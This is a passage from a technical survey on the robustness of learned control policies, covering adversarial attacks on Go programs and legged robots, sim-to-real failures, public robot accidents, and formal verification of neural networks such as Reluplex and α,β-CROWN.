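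Each row uses a different adversary, and some were trained more than others, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a weaker defense. More search usually helped the defender. Against the December 2023 program, the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI. Another adversary beat that program 91% of the time at 512 visits with a trick that didn't involve rings.

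After the nine rounds, the victim reliably beat all the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new one, which won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the victim. The new adversary also exploited a ring, but one with a somewhat different shape. A person who understands the trick can defend against all these variants about equally easily, but the network seems to have learned to defend against each one more or less separately.

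The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer designs cut the ring adversary's average success rate from 70% to 24%. It leaves other adversarial strategies to future work, and such strategies broke the earlier defenses in Go.

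### Walking robots

Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The policy had been trained with the published code of Rudin and colleagues. The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground while the learned adversary pushed its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with random pushes of the same maximum strength produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary made the robot fall every time.

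People also found it difficult to topple the simulated robot. One hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to try, using joysticks that controlled the pushes and part of the robot's steering, and three succeeded.

The second target was a far more robust controller, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition held underground. The adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

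- changes to the commanded velocity, of up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 radians per second
- errors of up to 3 degrees in the robot's estimate of its own orientation
- forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet, to imitate stumbling and slipping

No single kind of attack made the robot fall, but any combination of two did. In simulation, an adversary that could perceive the terrain steered the robot to the edge of some stairs before toppling it.

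The researchers then tried the attack on the physical robot, using only the commands and the orientation errors because they couldn't reproduce the forces accurately. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulated one had. When they scaled the errors down to 2 degrees, both robots stayed upright.

During retraining, the adversary replaced the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. New adversaries then failed to topple the robot, in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot still followed commands about as accurately as before. This is a much better outcome than in Go, possibly because these disturbances are small and tightly limited, while a Go opponent can spend a hundred moves setting up a position.

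In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. Their adversary could disturb the robot's observations, actions and motors, but it incurred a penalty for each step on which it did so. It therefore learned to wait until the robot was vulnerable. It did nothing on flat ground, then used a few disturbances to make the robot fall as it began to climb stairs. The table gives the success rates in simulation.

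| Training | Under random disturbances | Under the learned adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Domain randomization | 94.4% | 0% |
| Learned adversary | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The middle row shows how much a random test can miss. A policy that succeeded 94% of the time under random disturbances failed every time when an adversary chose disturbances within the same size limits. The 95.7% is harder to interpret, because Go programs also did well against the adversaries they had trained with and then lost to new ones.

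Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks only in simulation but tested the retrained policy on the physical robot, with 20 attempts on each terrain. Compared with domain randomization, adversarial training raised the success rate from 45% to 85% on stairs and from 55% to 90% on slopes. On grass it rose from 80% to 95%, a difference of three attempts that could easily be chance.

### What a search can prove

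*Falsification* means testing a claim by looking for a case that breaks it. If a guarantee allows no exceptions, a single failure within the states and disturbances it covers proves it false. For example, the original ANYmal controller has lost its balance on flat ground with permitted commands and orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, so nobody can truthfully guarantee that it stays upright under those conditions.

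A failure that occurs only in simulation disproves the guarantee only for the simulated robot, so someone still has to check the real one. A single failure also doesn't refute a probabilistic guarantee, such as "at most one fall per million steps", unless the tester knows how likely that failure is. The failure may not be the policy's fault, either. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) notes that searches in simulated traffic tend to find crashes that no driver could have avoided. Such a crash still disproves a guarantee that the car will never crash, but retraining the policy won't prevent it.

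A search that finds no failures does not prove that the region it searched contains none. Several of the searches described above missed failures that existed. The ANYmal adversary with the reversed reward never caused a fall, but the one with a better reward did. In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three of the victims looked fairly robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the final adversary beat all three. The 2-degree result for ANYmal is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers scaled down a sequence that worked at 3 degrees, and a different sequence might work at 2. Ruling out failures requires a method that covers every case in the region, such as a mathematical proof.

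A failed search can be evidence that a policy is robust if the same method reliably finds failures in similar policies. The failed attacks on the retrained ANYmal controller are encouraging for this reason. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical guarantee of finding every weakness, and that each run tends to settle on one kind of attack.

### Whether such failures would happen in ordinary use

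A warehouse robot doesn't normally face an opponent that has studied its weaknesses. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Random pushes never toppled ANYmal, which is evidence that such falls are rare when pushes are random.

There are still reasons to expect some of these failures in practice. Shi and colleagues measured orientation errors of almost 3 degrees at peak in a real ANYmal on a flat indoor floor. This is about the size the attack needed, although they didn't show that the harmful sequence arises by itself. *SafeFall* (2025), a study of how to protect falling humanoids, reports that real falls typically involve several faults at once, such as a slipping foot during a control delay. The G1's improvement on real stairs also suggests that training on the adversary's attacks prepared it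 for ordinary difficulties.

Rare failures matter more when there are many robots. Suppose a harmful sequence comes up by chance once in a million minutes of walking. One robot that walks an hour a day would encounter it about once in 46 years, but a fleet of 10,000 would encounter it about four times a week. People can also cause a failure on purpose once they know about it, as Go players did, and then past experience is no longer a good guide to how often it will happen.

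Some searches look for likely failures instead of any failure. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describes a method that uses a probability model of the disturbances and searches for the sequence

$$\max_{d_1, \dots, d_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(d_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that the system fails,}$$

and applies it to near collisions between aircraft that a prototype warning system should have prevented. Koren and Corso (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, point out that every other failure is at most as likely as the most likely one, which gives a bound. The bound applies to each sequence separately, though. If the most likely sequence has a probability of one in a billion, a million others that are almost as likely would together make failure about a one-in-a-thousand event. The bound also requires the search to have found the true maximum, and the probability model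 to be right. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) accordingly treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the total probability of failure as three different tasks.

### Retraining on the failures

Shi and colleagues built a small example in which retraining against one weakness left another. They trained a simulated ANYmal with pushes from the front and back but none from the side. The first adversary toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the robot resisted leftward pushes much better, but a second adversary found that it was still vulnerable to rightward ones. A second round of retraining fixed that. The researchers knew there were two sides to check in this case, but the number of remaining weaknesses is generally unknown.

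*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) found a similar pattern on a humanoid robot. Defenses fixed specific failures, later attacks targeted those defenses, and some kinds of attack remained unsolved.

Retraining can also make a policy worse at its normal task. When Zhang and colleagues let the adversary disturb the humanoid at every step, the retrained policy became too cautious, and it performed worse without disturbances than a policy trained with domain randomization.

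Tseng and colleagues found that learning to defend against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and they think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. But in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them.

Controllers that don't use neural networks can have this problem too. Shi and colleagues also used their method to topple a simulated robot whose controller plans its movements from explicit equations of motion. Engineers therefore can't avoid these failures just by returning to an older kind of controller, which would also need evidence that it is safe.

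## Failures on physical robots

Tests on physical robots reveal failures that simulated tests miss. A policy can fail because the robot's body and motors, the ground, the camera images or the maneuver differ from those in training. Several of these differences can contribute to one fall, and researchers often introduce more than one in the same test.

### The body and its motors

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) trained two groups of walking policies for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The groups differed only in whether the reward penalized the mechanical energy the joints use. In simulation, the policies without the penalty managed harder terrain, reaching an average level of 3.7 in a curriculum that gets harder as the robots improve, compared with 3.1 for the others. On the physical robot, the policies with the penalty did better. In these tests, the researchers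 commanded a speed of 1 meter per second, made five attempts per course, and counted any human intervention as a failure.

| Course | Without energy penalty | With energy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 12% ramp up, 10 cm platform | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 10 cm and 20 cm platforms, 25% ramp down | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The policy without the penalty had learned to bound, with all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time. The policy with the penalty trotted and always kept at least one foot on the ground. A late command does more harm when a robot is in the air because the robot has nothing to push against.

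Kordos and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a delay of 20 milliseconds, or one control step, to the simulation. The typical speed error rose from 0.17 to 0.47 m/s for the bounding policy, but only from 0.19 to 0.26 m/s for the trotting policy. Timing is therefore a likely reason for the failures, although the test didn't show that a delay caused any particular one. An engineer choosing by simulated terrain level alone would have picked the policy that failed every attempt at the hardest course.

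The researchers also trained policies without any limits on joint torque, joint speed or similar quantities. These policies still climbed moderately difficult terrain in simulation, but they had learned to do so by relying on motor performance available only in the simulator. In about 53% of time steps, the worst-affected joint exceeded a limit that the researchers consider necessary for the real robot.

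### Soft ground

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary domain randomization with its own method on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 centimeters tall that weighs about 100 kilograms. TOCABI's motors drive its joints through gears with a ratio of 100 to 1, which makes their behavior hard to model.

Their argument begins with the equation a simulator uses to compute movement:

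$$M\ddot q + C + G + \tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}}.$$

Here $q$ is the list of joint positions and $\tau_{\text{input}}$ the torques from the motors. The terms on the left stand for inertia, effects of speed, gravity and contact with the ground. Domain randomization changes these terms, for example by making a leg heavier. We can write each term as its normal value, marked with a bar, plus a change, and then move all the changes to the right:

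$$\bar M\ddot q + \bar C + \bar G + \bar\tau_{\text{contact}} = \tau_{\text{input}} + \tau_{\text{DR}}(s; p).$$

A robot with randomized parameters $p$ therefore moves exactly like the normal robot with an extra joint torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}$ that depends on the state $s$. The simulator's formulas determine what forms this torque can take. If the real world differs from the simulator in a way these forms don't cover, widening the parameter ranges won't reproduce the difference.

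If a simulator models friction in a joint as proportional to the joint's speed, randomizing the friction produces extra torques of the form $-b\dot q$, with many values of $b$. If the real joint is slightly springy, the extra torque is $-k(q - q_0)$, which no value of $b$ can reproduce because it depends on position instead of speed.

Cha and colleagues generate the extra torque with a small neural network, whose weights they draw at random at the start of each simulated run and never train. Because the network receives the robot's state as input, its torque can depend on position, speed and ground contact in complicated ways. They capped the torque at 50 newton-meters per joint and also pushed the robot's base with up to 80 newtons. They left half of the simulated robots undisturbed so that the policy could learn a normal gait. The third method in the comparison applied random forces that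 didn't depend on the state.

The researchers then tested the policies in a different simulator, with a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. In one test they added springs to the joints, which had been absent from every policy's training. The table shows average speeds in m/s.

| Simulated test | Domain randomization | Random forces | Torque networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal joints | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
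| Highest joint friction and damping in the randomization range | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Springs in the joints | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

With springs, two of the three policies trained with domain randomization collapsed and the third didn't move forward. The torque networks helped, but the robot still walked at less than half the commanded speed. One possible reason is that the springs pull harder than any torque network did in training when a joint is more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) from its starting position, the angle at which they exert 50 newton-meters.

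Cha and colleagues tested policies trained with domain randomization, random forces, or torque networks on a physical robot. All three methods worked about equally well on an uneven and slippery laboratory floor. The robot then had to try to cross a gym mat 6 centimeters thick at 0.4 m/s, using three policies per method, each from a separate training run. It fell with all three policies trained with domain randomization and crossed the mat with all three trained with torque networks, while random forces gave mixed results. Domain randomization had varied the friction of the ground but not its softness, which many simulators don't allow users to change during training.

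In the mat test, the robot also had different feet, each 3 kilograms heavier, and extra batteries on its body. In a simulated test with a similar result, the robot collapsed within six seconds under all three domain-randomization policies and walked for the full minute under all three torque-network policies. But that test also combined soft ground with rough terrain and altered feet, so neither test isolates the effect of softness.

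The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage, because the domain-randomization policies reached only about half the commanded speed even with normal joints. Better-tuned policies might have crossed the mat, although the researchers did try narrower and wider randomization ranges and used the ones that gave the most accurate forward speed.

Torque networks still depend on human choices. Someone has to set the maximum torque, and Cha and colleagues assumed that the simulator's errors are smallest when the robot is motionless, in its default pose and touching nothing. The method also changes only how the robot moves, so a policy trained this way gets no practice with false sensor readings.

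### Corrupted camera images

A robot without a camera detects a stair by hitting it with its foot. A camera lets the robot prepare for the stair, but it also gives the policy a new kind of input that can be wrong.

Engineers often train vision policies in two stages, called *teacher-student training*. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, using information a real robot wouldn't have, such as an exact map of the terrain heights. The student then learns to produce the teacher's actions from camera images. The version used here follows DAgger, with the teacher as the expert, so the student also learns what to do after its own mistakes. But if the teacher always had a perfect map, it never learned to walk without one, so the student can't learn that from it.

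In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added that missing practice to the training of a Go2 with a depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view. They blanked the teacher's map in about 40% of its runs on ordinary terrain. While training the student, they corrupted its images in bursts of a tenth of a second to five seconds, by blocking the whole image, adding random noise or covering parts of it with large rectangles. They also blanked the teacher's map during each burst, so its actions were examples of walking blind. The student also learned a *gate*, a component that estimates whether the images are usable and shuts them out if they aren't.

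The researchers compared this with two reduced versions in simulation, using the same three types of corruption at greater strength. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 100 runs that succeeded.

| Terrain | Teacher always had its map | Teacher practiced without map, no gate | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough, flat | 0 | 96 | 100 |
| Uphill | 0 | 79 | 99 |
| Downhill | 0 | 84 | 100 |
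| Upstairs | 0 | 73 | 95 |
| Downstairs | 0 | 91 | 100 |

Most of the improvement comes from the teacher's practice without a map. The gate adds between 4 and 22 percentage points.

The gate was less reliable with unfamiliar kinds of corruption. It failed to reject corrupted images in 3% of time steps when the type of corruption had been used in training, and in 24% when the type was new (stripes or oval patches that imitate reflections). It almost never rejected good images in either case. A component meant to protect the policy from unfamiliar input can therefore extrapolate poorly too.

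Wang and colleagues also tested the full method on the physical robot. They covered the camera, shone a flashlight into it, waved a mirror in front of it, and used software to blur the images over time, blank them or add noise. They tested each disturbance five times at each of three commanded speeds, both on flat ground and on stairs, for 180 trials in all. The robot failed in seven, all on stairs. Five of these failures occurred with the blur, including three in the five stair trials at 1 m/s.

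Blur over time was not one of the three types of corruption in the student's training bursts. It may also be harder for the gate to recognize, because it leaves an image that looks like real terrain but is partly out of date.

Seven failures in 180 trials is a good record, but the commanded speed was zero in 60 of those trials. The researchers also didn't test the reduced versions on hardware with corrupted images, so the evidence that blind practice made the difference comes from simulation.

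In training, Wang and colleagues blanked the map on rough ground, slopes and stairs but not on obstacles such as wide gaps, because a robot that can't see a gap can't time its jump. If the camera fails during the run-up to a gap, this training gives the robot no tested way to continue.

### Demanding maneuvers

A robot that walks reliably can still fail to jump, because jumping uses its motors near their limits. When Wang and colleagues simulated the Go2 robot with its listed maximum joint torque of 45 newton-meters, aggressive movements transferred poorly to the real robot. Lowering the simulated limit to 30 newton-meters improved transfer substantially. A slow walk might never have revealed the error, since it may not need that much torque.

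In the final tests, each policy made ten attempts at each size of obstacle, using clean camera images. All the policies were reliable on small gaps and low platforms, and differences appeared only as the obstacles grew, so a success rate for "jumping" means little without the size of the jump.

In *Toward Robust, Contact-Aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Gu (2026) trained a policy for the humanoid robot Digit to copy a conventional controller, then improved the policy with reinforcement learning. The second stage made the robot swing its feet inward and stand with them closer together, which helped it follow sideways speed commands more accurately in the training simulator. In another simulator or on the real robot, the same gait made leg collisions and tripping more likely.

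Gu prevented this by making the policy keep copying the conventional controller to some extent during the second stage. In the hardware comparison, only this policy reached 1.5 m/s and crossed every terrain, including slopes, uneven ground and sand that it had not trained on. The wider stance probably gives the robot a margin for error, which earns no reward in an accurate simulation but matters when the real robot behaves slightly differently.

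### Hazards that are missing from the list

Like domain randomization, the newer training methods train the policy only on problems that engineers chose in advance. Torque networks cover a much wider range of errors in the physics, up to a chosen strength. Teacher-student training covers the problems the teacher was trained on and the types of image corruption used to train the student.

Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues at ANYbotics, which makes ANYmal, automated some of this selection in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026). They trained a second network to predict how much unsafe behavior would follow from a given state, then repeated the terrains and random events with the worst predictions more often during training, without changing the policy's reward. In simulation, the robot's base collided within two seconds about seven times as often from the 10% of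 states with the highest predicted risk as from the average state.

The researchers still had to define "unsafe". Their definition included tilting too far, folding the legs too close to the body, and hitting something with a thigh or shank (the lower leg), but not scuffing a foot. They tested three kinds of training by having a real ANYmal cross a 25-centimeter-high step, with three policies per kind and 100 crossings per policy. One comparison method, "learning progress", chose conditions according to how much the policy's reward in them was improving.

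| Per 100 crossings | Standard curriculum | Learning progress | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings with a shank collision | 25.7 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| Foot scuffs | 31.0 | 14.3 | 29.0 |

Training on predicted risk reduced crossings with shank collisions by 63% compared with training on learning progress, but it doubled foot scuffs. Ovinnikov and colleagues suggest that the method moved some of the contact from the shank to the foot. That may be a good trade-off for this robot, but it also shows that a policy can improve on every hazard in the definition while getting worse at something outside it.

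The automatic selection can only vary the simulator settings it controls. If none of them makes the ground soft, the second network may predict danger correctly in every simulated state and still never place the robot on a mat.

### Policies that cope with new terrain

Learned policies can work outside their training conditions. Heyrman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1 that receives terrain heights only within a 35-centimeter square around each of its next two predicted footsteps. A small network predicts where those footsteps will land from the robot's motion and the commanded speed.

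Training included stairs, stepping stones, boxes and slopes. The tests added five new kinds of terrain, including long waves, pallets and gaps 35 centimeters wide. Heyrman and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs per terrain for each of five trained policies. They repeated this for several other ways of giving a policy the terrain map. All figures are percentages.

| What the policy receives | Success, training terrain | Success, new terrain | Falls, training terrain | Falls, new terrain |
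|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrain around the predicted footsteps | 84.6 | 83.1 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Complete map | 81.6 | 80.8 | 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Complete map, summarized by an attention network | 84.3 | 83.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Complete map, summarized by a convolutional network | 81.9 | 78.5 | 5.4 | 13.3 |

"Success" here is the distance the robot covered as a percentage of the distance it would have covered at the commanded speed. A robot that never falls but walks slightly slower than commanded scores below 100%. By this measure, the new policy lost only 1.5 percentage points on unfamiliar terrain.

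The number of falls rose by more than half, though, and it rose for every method in the table. With the convolutional network, success dropped by only 3.4 points while falls more than doubled. The last two columns are therefore the relevant ones for safety. These policies had the same reward, training terrains and learning algorithm, so how a policy receives information about its surroundings can greatly affect how often it falls in new ones.

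Because the policy's input is restricted, an object approaching from the side would appear in it late or not at all. The researchers did not test that case.

On the physical G1, the policy crossed a 55-centimeter gap and jumped down from a height of 60 centimeters, both beyond anything in its training. It slowed down before each, although the training did not explicitly reward this. The demonstration shows that the policy can perform these maneuvers, but not how often it succeeds.

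In *Learning Terrain Aware Bipedal Locomotion via Reduced Dimensional Perceptual Representations*, Castillo, Lodha and Hereid (2025) report similar robustness for a simulated Digit robot. After training, they widened the terrain parameter ranges by about 20% and counted a run as successful if the robot walked for nine seconds without falling. The success rate stayed high on hills and irregular steps and dropped slightly on slopes and stairs.

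This was a mild test. For example, the maximum stair height increased from 25 to 27.5 centimeters. The wider ranges also included the original ones, so some of the test terrains were probably not new at all. The new terrain types in Heyrman and colleagues' study are stronger evidence.

Cha and colleagues' simulated policies also performed well when most ranges were about 10% wider than in training. Success fell from 94.1% to 89.5% for domain randomization and from 99.7% to 98.4% for torque networks, even though the torque-network policies had trained without randomized masses, friction or joint damping. The mat and the joint springs, which changed the kind of physics instead of the size of a parameter, reduced performance far more.

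Ovinnikov and colleagues had a physical robot climb up and down a fixed staircase 50 times with each of two policies. The policy from the standard curriculum completed 49 round trips and got stuck once, while the one trained on predicted risk completed all 50. The two were almost equal in completion and speed, but the first hit the stairs with a shank in 33 of its 50 trips, and the second never did.

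Those results apply to one staircase at one speed, and a policy that nearly always succeeds on easy stairs can still fail often when the task gets harder. In simulation, the researchers made the stairs harder and raised the commanded speed at the same time. Policies from the standard curriculum succeeded in 99.99% of runs at the easiest setting and 57.75% at the hardest, while policies trained on predicted risk succeeded in 100% and 62.46%. These simulated tests used the teacher policies, whereas the physical robot ran student policies trained from them.

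### How small hardware trials are

Hardware tests usually include far fewer runs than simulated ones. The gym-mat result is based on three policies per training method. Kordos and colleagues made five attempts per course, and Wang and colleagues made five for each combination of corruption, speed and ground. Five successes out of five are weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fails one time in ten would achieve that more often than not.

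Small trials can still reveal large differences. On the mat, the three policies trained with domain randomization fell, and the three trained with torque networks crossed. If the training method made no difference and three of the six were going to fall anyway, there would be a one in twenty chance that all three domain-randomization policies would be the ones to fall. The result supports the claim that torque networks helped on this mat, but it gives no useful estimate of how often a robot trained with them would fall on soft ground in general.

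Repeating a test with the same policy also doesn't show how a policy from another training run would behave. On ANYmal's step, the three policies from the standard curriculum averaged 31 foot scuffs per 100 crossings, with a standard deviation of 24.6, although their training differed only in its random elements. If a company tests a policy 100 times and later retrains it after a minor software update, the old results may not describe the new policy, even if the training method is the same.

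Dangerous tests may also never be run. In the outdoor trials with Digit, Gu left some combinations of policy and terrain untested for safety reasons, so the number of recorded falls understates how often the weaker policies would have fallen.

### Accidents in public

Robots also fail outside laboratories, where more people may see the failure but less information is usually available about its cause. On October 22, 2026, Unitree's new humanoid H2-X failed a side flip and lost part of a leg during a kung fu demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou, China, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Unitree had presented the robot the day before and intends it for security and emergency rescue work.

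Three days later, the company had not commented publicly on the accident or answered the newspaper's questions. People on the social media platform Weibo suggested better motion algorithms, a more rigid structure, stronger materials and more testing. Any of these might have helped, but they address different causes. The leg may have broken because the robot landed badly, or a weakness in the leg may have made the flip fail. A slippery stage, an overheated motor or a mistake by the operator could also have caused the accident.

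An accident without a published cause therefore can't count as a case of failed extrapolation. Investigators would first have to establish that a learned policy was controlling the robot, since engineers can also program a flip by hand. They would then have to compare the conditions the policy was trained under with a recording of the robot's state just before the accident. If the policy had been trained on this flip many times under the same conditions, the failure would be an ordinary error within its training range. The TOCABI researchers, by contrast, knew the training conditions, deliberately changed the ground and the robot, and could compare several policies on the same mat.

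A single accident also doesn't establish a failure rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many flips the robot had attempted. Unitree's earlier video of the H2-X flipping off a platform about 4 meters high doesn't establish one either, because a promotional video can leave out failed attempts.

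## Mathematical proofs about a policy's single decisions

A test on a robot or in a simulator covers only the states it visits. A *verifier* is a program that checks every input in a chosen region, so its result also holds for inputs that never came up in training or testing. It can do this because a trained network is a fixed formula, and a program can evaluate a formula on whole ranges of numbers at once.

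The most mature verifiers analyze one decision at a time. They determine which actions the policy could choose across a set of possible inputs, but not what happens afterward.

### Checking a region of inputs

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state the problem in terms of a network $f$, a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of forbidden outputs $\mathcal{Y}$. The network satisfies the safety property if

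$$f(x) \notin \mathcal{Y} \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

Suppose a wheeled robot measures distances with a laser scanner and chooses between going forward, left and right. $\mathcal{X}$ could contain every set of readings the scanner might return, within its margin of error, when an obstacle is directly ahead. $\mathcal{Y}$ would contain every output that makes the robot choose "forward".

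Many verifiers compute a set that contains every output the network can produce on $\mathcal{X}$. This set is usually an *over-approximation*, which means it may also contain outputs the network never produces. If it doesn't overlap $\mathcal{Y}$, the property holds everywhere in $\mathcal{X}$. If it does overlap, the network may be unsafe, or the approximation may be too loose. A verifier is *sound* if it never declares an unsafe network safe.

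Take a network with one input and two ReLUs,

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x), \qquad 0 \le x \le 1,$$

and forbid outputs above 0.6. The simplest method replaces each number with an interval. Since $x$ lies between 0 and 1, both $x - 0.5$ and $0.5 - x$ lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each ReLU therefore outputs something between 0 and 0.5, and the sum is at most 1. This bound is correct, but it proves nothing, because it allows outputs between 0.6 and 1.

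The bound is loose because the two ReLUs can never both be on, and the intervals don't record this. We can fix that by splitting the input range at 0.5:

- For $0 \le x \le 0.5$, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second at most 0.5, so $y \le 0.5$.
- For $0.5 \le x \le 1$, the second outputs 0 and the first at most 0.5, so again $y \le 0.5$.

The two halves cover the whole range, so no input can produce an output above 0.6.

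If we forbid outputs above 0.4 instead, no amount of splitting will prove the property, because the output at $x = 0$ is 0.5. A good verifier also searches for such counterexamples and reports them.

### Exact solving and the ACAS Xu networks

An early way to get a definite answer was to treat each ReLU as either on or off. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and standard algorithms can quickly determine whether it can produce a forbidden output. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states, or about $10^{90}$ for 300 ReLUs.

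*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced an algorithm that avoids most of these cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. The algorithm treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to mismatch. As it searches for a violation, it repairs these mismatches one by one, and it splits a ReLU into two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable. After it had split about 10% of the ReLUs, the narrowed ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

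They tested it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid a collision. The original design used a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which could be too large for certified aircraft hardware. To replace it, engineers trained 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. The networks learned to approximate the table, whereas the walking policies learned by trial and error. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

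One property required that the networks never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead, within specified input ranges. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks tested in just under eight hours in total. Another property took about four and a half days to prove for 41 networks, and the program ran out of time on four more. Engineers had previously tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out bad inputs between the tested ones.

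A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated instruction when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this behavior acceptable. The networks have a strong bias toward repeating the previous instruction, even when the other aircraft is far away. So the fault was in the property. Leaving a hazard out of a property is more dangerous, because proving the property then gives no assurance about that hazard.

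### Better bounds and fewer splits

Current verifiers mostly avoid exact solving until they need it. They compute cheap bounds first and split only where the bounds are too loose. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, uses straight lines instead of plain intervals. If the input $z$ of a ReLU lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

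In the example above, $l = -0.5$ and $u = 0.5$ for both ReLUs. The upper lines are therefore

$$\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5) \le 0.5x, \qquad \text{ReLU}(0.5 - x) \le 0.5 - 0.5x.$$

When we add them, the $x$ terms cancel, leaving $y \le 0.5$. The lines show how each ReLU depends on $x$, so we can prove the property without any splitting.

In larger networks, the bounds from these lines are often too loose. The program then adjusts the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten them. If that fails, it splits the problem, either by dividing the input range or by treating a ReLU as on in one branch and off in the other. The β part of the method uses the assumptions of each branch when computing its bounds. Graphics cards can process many branches at once.

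The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition shows how far these methods have come. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). That year, α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, a verifier its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 2,279 points.

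The competition includes 186 problems on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in 47, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many. Some of these problems originally took days. Part of the speedup comes from better hardware, but checking these networks is now routine.

Verifiers are software and can have bugs. Ladner and colleagues report 94 answers from NeuralSAT and 58 from another tool, nnenum, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, on a set of problems designed to hide counterexamples from the usual search methods. Rounding can also cause errors. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones, so an output very close to the boundary of the forbidden set can fall on either side. Katz and colleagues acknowledged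 that rounding also kept Reluplex from being strictly sound. Safety-critical systems would benefit from verifiers that produce proofs a separate, simpler program could check. The competition's organizers want to require such proofs eventually.

### Counting and locating unsafe inputs

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates such a property is NP-complete. Every known algorithm for problems of this kind takes exponential time in the worst case. Some networks, such as those for ACAS Xu, can still be verified in practice, but a method that is fast for all networks is unlikely to exist.

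A yes-or-no answer is also of limited use when the answer is "unsafe". Two policies may both have counterexamples, although one fails on a tiny sliver of inputs and the other on most of them. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore proposed to measure the *violation rate*,

$$\text{VR} = \frac{\text{number of unsafe inputs in } \mathcal{X}}{\text{number of inputs in } \mathcal{X}},$$

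after rounding the inputs to a finite grid. In the two-ReLU example, with outputs above 0.4 forbidden, the unsafe inputs are those below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the violation rate is about 20%.

Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any unsafe inputs and whether it contains any safe ones. If it contains both, the method splits the region in half and checks each half the same way. It stops when every part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe parts. They proved that counting the unsafe inputs is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as determining whether any exist, and probably much harder.

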